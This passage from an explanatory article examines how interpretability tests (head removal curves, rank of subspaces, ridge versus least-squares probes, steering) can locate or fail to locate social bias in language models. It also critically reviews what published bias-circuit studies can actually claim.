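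A fairer random control could overturn the low-rank explanation. If random directions with as much variance as the eight chosen directions also lowered the bias by about 80%, the chosen subspace would not be specific to the bias. The claim about many heads could be wrong even if the low-rank explanation is right. If removing ten more heads along with the first eight eliminated the bias, a small circuit with backup heads would be a better explanation, even if those heads all wrote to one subspace.

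Low rank is also weak evidence by itself. Nakamura compared the activations of three models on pairs of unrelated categories, such as English and French text, and found low ranks too. He warns that a computation spread over many parts will look low-rank if it writes its result into a small subspace. In the invented case, the auditor has learned where the model carries the bias but not how the model computes it.

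### When the tests conflict

**When effects are concentrated but the removal curve is flat**, a common cause besides backups is that the ranking and the curve measure different things. In *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, for example, a few edges had most of the estimated attribution, but patching them left most of the bias.

A similar mismatch occurs when the auditor copies a whole activation but deletes only part of it. At layer 22 of a Mamba model, Jiang copied one activation from another run and recovered 97.5% of the difference in logits on the Parity task, but deleting a probe's direction had no clear effect at any layer. Deleting part of an activation can leave behind other versions of the answer, all of which are included when the whole activation is copied.

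Ranking the heads again after each removal will show whether backup heads are responsible. If the bias collapses once the new top-ranked heads are also removed, a circuit with backups is the likely explanation. If removing the heads on each new list lowers the bias only slightly, no small set of heads carries it, although a small subspace still might.

Researchers sometimes skip this step. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment on BERT in which removing a gender direction from one attention head had very little effect, but removing it in the upper layers had a larger effect. The paper takes this as a sign that gender information is distributed over heads and layers. However, the result would be the same if only two heads carried the information and each could make up for the loss of the other.

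**If the removal curve is steep but the rank is high**, a few heads may each write in several directions, like the head in the earlier example that used different directions for nurses, secretaries and librarians. In that case, the circuit explanation is true but the single-feature explanation is false. Jahan found some evidence of this. When sentences were changed from "he" to "she", the changes in a head's output pointed in several directions rather than one. Removing four directions from each of 20 heads can affect up to 80 directions in the residual stream.

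The high rank may also arise in layers after the heads. If a head writes a signal along one direction, the neurons in a later MLP layer may respond to it at different thresholds and each write a different vector, spreading the signal across many dimensions. The auditor should therefore plot the rank curve just after the heads write as well as at later points. If the rank is low just after the heads, a small circuit and a single feature may both be correct descriptions.

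**Strong probe, no effect.** The probe itself may be at fault. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) compared ordinary least-squares probes with ridge probes, which minimise

Σ(y − w·h)² + λ‖w‖²

where y is the property, h the activation and w the probe's weights. Least squares is the case λ = 0. Suppose one coordinate of the activations varies by about 1 and predicts the property fairly well, while another varies by only 0.01 and predicts it perfectly. A least-squares probe will give the tiny coordinate a weight of about 100. The ridge penalty makes that weight expensive, so a ridge probe prefers the larger coordinate, which later layers are more likely to use.

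In Llama-2-7B, the least-squares probe had an intervention loss of 13.7, the same as making no intervention. The ridge probe reduced the loss to 7.1, close to the 6.4 for distributed alignment search. The ridge penalty λ was chosen to minimise this loss, which gives the ridge probe an advantage, but the least-squares probe had no effect. Testing on new data revealed the problem in Llama, where the least-squares probe's prediction error rose from 0.05 to 0.38. The same test failed to reveal it in a second, artificial setting, where the probe that was useless for intervention still predicted new examples about ten times as accurately as the useful one. An auditor should therefore try a ridge probe or a difference of means before concluding that a model doesn't use the information a probe can read.

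The tests may also have measured different parts of the model. Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, studied three models with eight or nine billion parameters in four languages. Their probes distinguished stereotyped answers from correct ones best in the middle layers. Gradient estimates of each layer's influence on the answer peaked at the last layer, 36% to 53% of the model's depth beyond the probes' best layer. They conclude that researchers need to measure how well a layer distinguishes the answers separately from how much it influences them.

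That advice is sensible, but the distance between the peaks doesn't show that the model fails to use the information in the layers between them. The probes used an average over the whole text, including the answer, while the gradient estimates measured what pushed the model toward an answer. The last layer's activation also directly determines the output, so it has a large effect whatever the earlier layers contribute.

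A third possibility is that the model represents a group but later layers cancel the effect of that representation on the decision. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was associated with Black or White Americans. Approval rates were the same for both groups, but the distance between their average activations grew through the network until the second-to-last layer. Adding the difference between these averages to the activations for White applicants in the middle layers reversed almost all of the decisions. Subtracting it from the activations for Black applicants had much less effect. In Qwen2.5-14B, the change to Black applicants' activations had the larger effect.

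Tripathy and Buckmann infer that instruction tuning suppresses racial information without eliminating it. However, they steered the model by 5 to 40 times the average difference between the groups. The reversals show how the model can respond to activations shifted this far, but real names may never shift them as much. And since the decisions showed no bias, a removal curve or rank curve would have had no reduction to measure. An auditor in this position should look for prompts that produce the bias, as Karvonen and Marks did by adding company descriptions to hiring prompts.

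If erasure still has no effect when the probe is good, the erasure is complete and the location is matched, the auditor can conclude that the model doesn't need the linearly readable property at that layer. Jiang found this in only one training run.

### What the published studies can claim

None of the main studies of social bias ran all four tests on the same bias, and no other published study seems to have done so.

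| Study | Tests run | What the results support |
|---|---|---|
| Vig and colleagues | Mediation effects of heads and neurons; joint patching | A few heads are enough to shift the score |
| Jeoung and Diesner | Mediation effects in several versions of GPT-2 | The top-ranked heads differ between versions |
| Ahsan and colleagues | Patching of single layers and groups of layers | Some layers can change a patient's gender or race |
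| Chandna and colleagues | Gradient ranking; removal of more and more edges | Some edges have larger estimated effects than others |
| *Localized, unstable, and entangled* | Gradient ranking; removal curve with random edges | The top edges matter more than random ones, but most of the bias survives |
| Shan and Mueller | Removal of features chosen by attribution or correlation | Racial stereotypes can fall while name recognition survives |
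| Karvonen and Marks | Removal of one direction per layer | One direction per layer carries most of the hiring bias they measured |
| Jahan | Gradient ranking; removal of 1 to 20 heads; removal of four directions per head | A small part of each head's output carries much of the pronoun gap |
| Tumurchuluun and colleagues | Probes; gradient estimates; removal of single features | Probes read stereotyped answers best well before the last layer |
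| Tripathy and Buckmann | Average differences; steering | Strong steering along a racial direction can reverse decisions |

Summaries of this work can overstate what the tests show. The survey *Gender Bias in Transformer Models* (2023) reports that Vig and colleagues found gender bias to be concentrated in a limited part of the network. The mediation effects they measured were concentrated, but this doesn't show whether removing that part would end the bias.

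Jahan came closest to running all four tests. The head rankings fell off sharply after the first few heads, and editing eight or ten heads achieved most of the reduction that editing 20 did. To complete the set, Jahan would have to measure mediation effects instead of sensitivity to attention weights, publish the results for one, two and eight directions per head, add comparisons with random heads and random directions, and train a new probe after each removal. These models have at most 144 heads, so the extra experiments would take little compute.

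### Are the thresholds arbitrary?

"Steep", "low-rank" and "concentrated" have no agreed cut-offs. For example, *Localized, unstable, and entangled* defines its circuits as the top 300 edges, but says that it chose this number for computational reasons and may have missed weaker pathways.

Counts of directions also depend on choices that have little to do with the model. Nakamura found that 12 directions hold 95% of the variance in how instruction tuning changed Llama-3.1-8B's activations on harmful requests. After subtracting the average change, Nakamura counted 78.

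An auditor can compare how concentrated two biases are in the same model without setting a threshold for "concentrated". Suppose that removing 1, 8 and 64 heads lowers a gender bias by 40%, 60% and 80%, and a religious bias by 10%, 30% and 50%. The gender bias is more concentrated in heads at all three points. If the religious figures were instead 10%, 70% and 90%, the curves would cross, and which bias counted as more concentrated would depend on the number of heads removed. The auditor should then report both curves.

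*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a comparison of this kind for models that adjust recommendations to a user's apparent race, gender or age. When prompts to Mistral-7B hinted at both race and gender, removing the gender direction lowered the score for gender-related recommendations by 0.169 and changed the score for race-related ones by only 0.004. Removing the race direction raised the score for race-related recommendations by only 0.006. In this model, the gender direction therefore accounts for more of the gender bias than the race direction does of the race bias. But some edits were up to five times as strong as a deletion, so they reversed the value along a direction instead of just removing it.

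Comparisons still need matched conditions. Ahsan and colleagues found race harder to change than gender, while Shan and Mueller's best feature sets reduced racial stereotypes far more than gender stereotypes. But the two studies used different models, units and tasks, and even within Shan and Mueller's experiment, the scores for race and gender had different maximums.

An average can also hide differences between professions within one bias. On Shan and Mueller's scale from 0 to 2, removing the same race features lowered the score by 1.45 for sheriffs and 1.27 for engineers, but raised it by 0.36 for janitors and 0.26 for carpenters. An auditor who compares race with gender should therefore plot the curves for each profession as well as the average.
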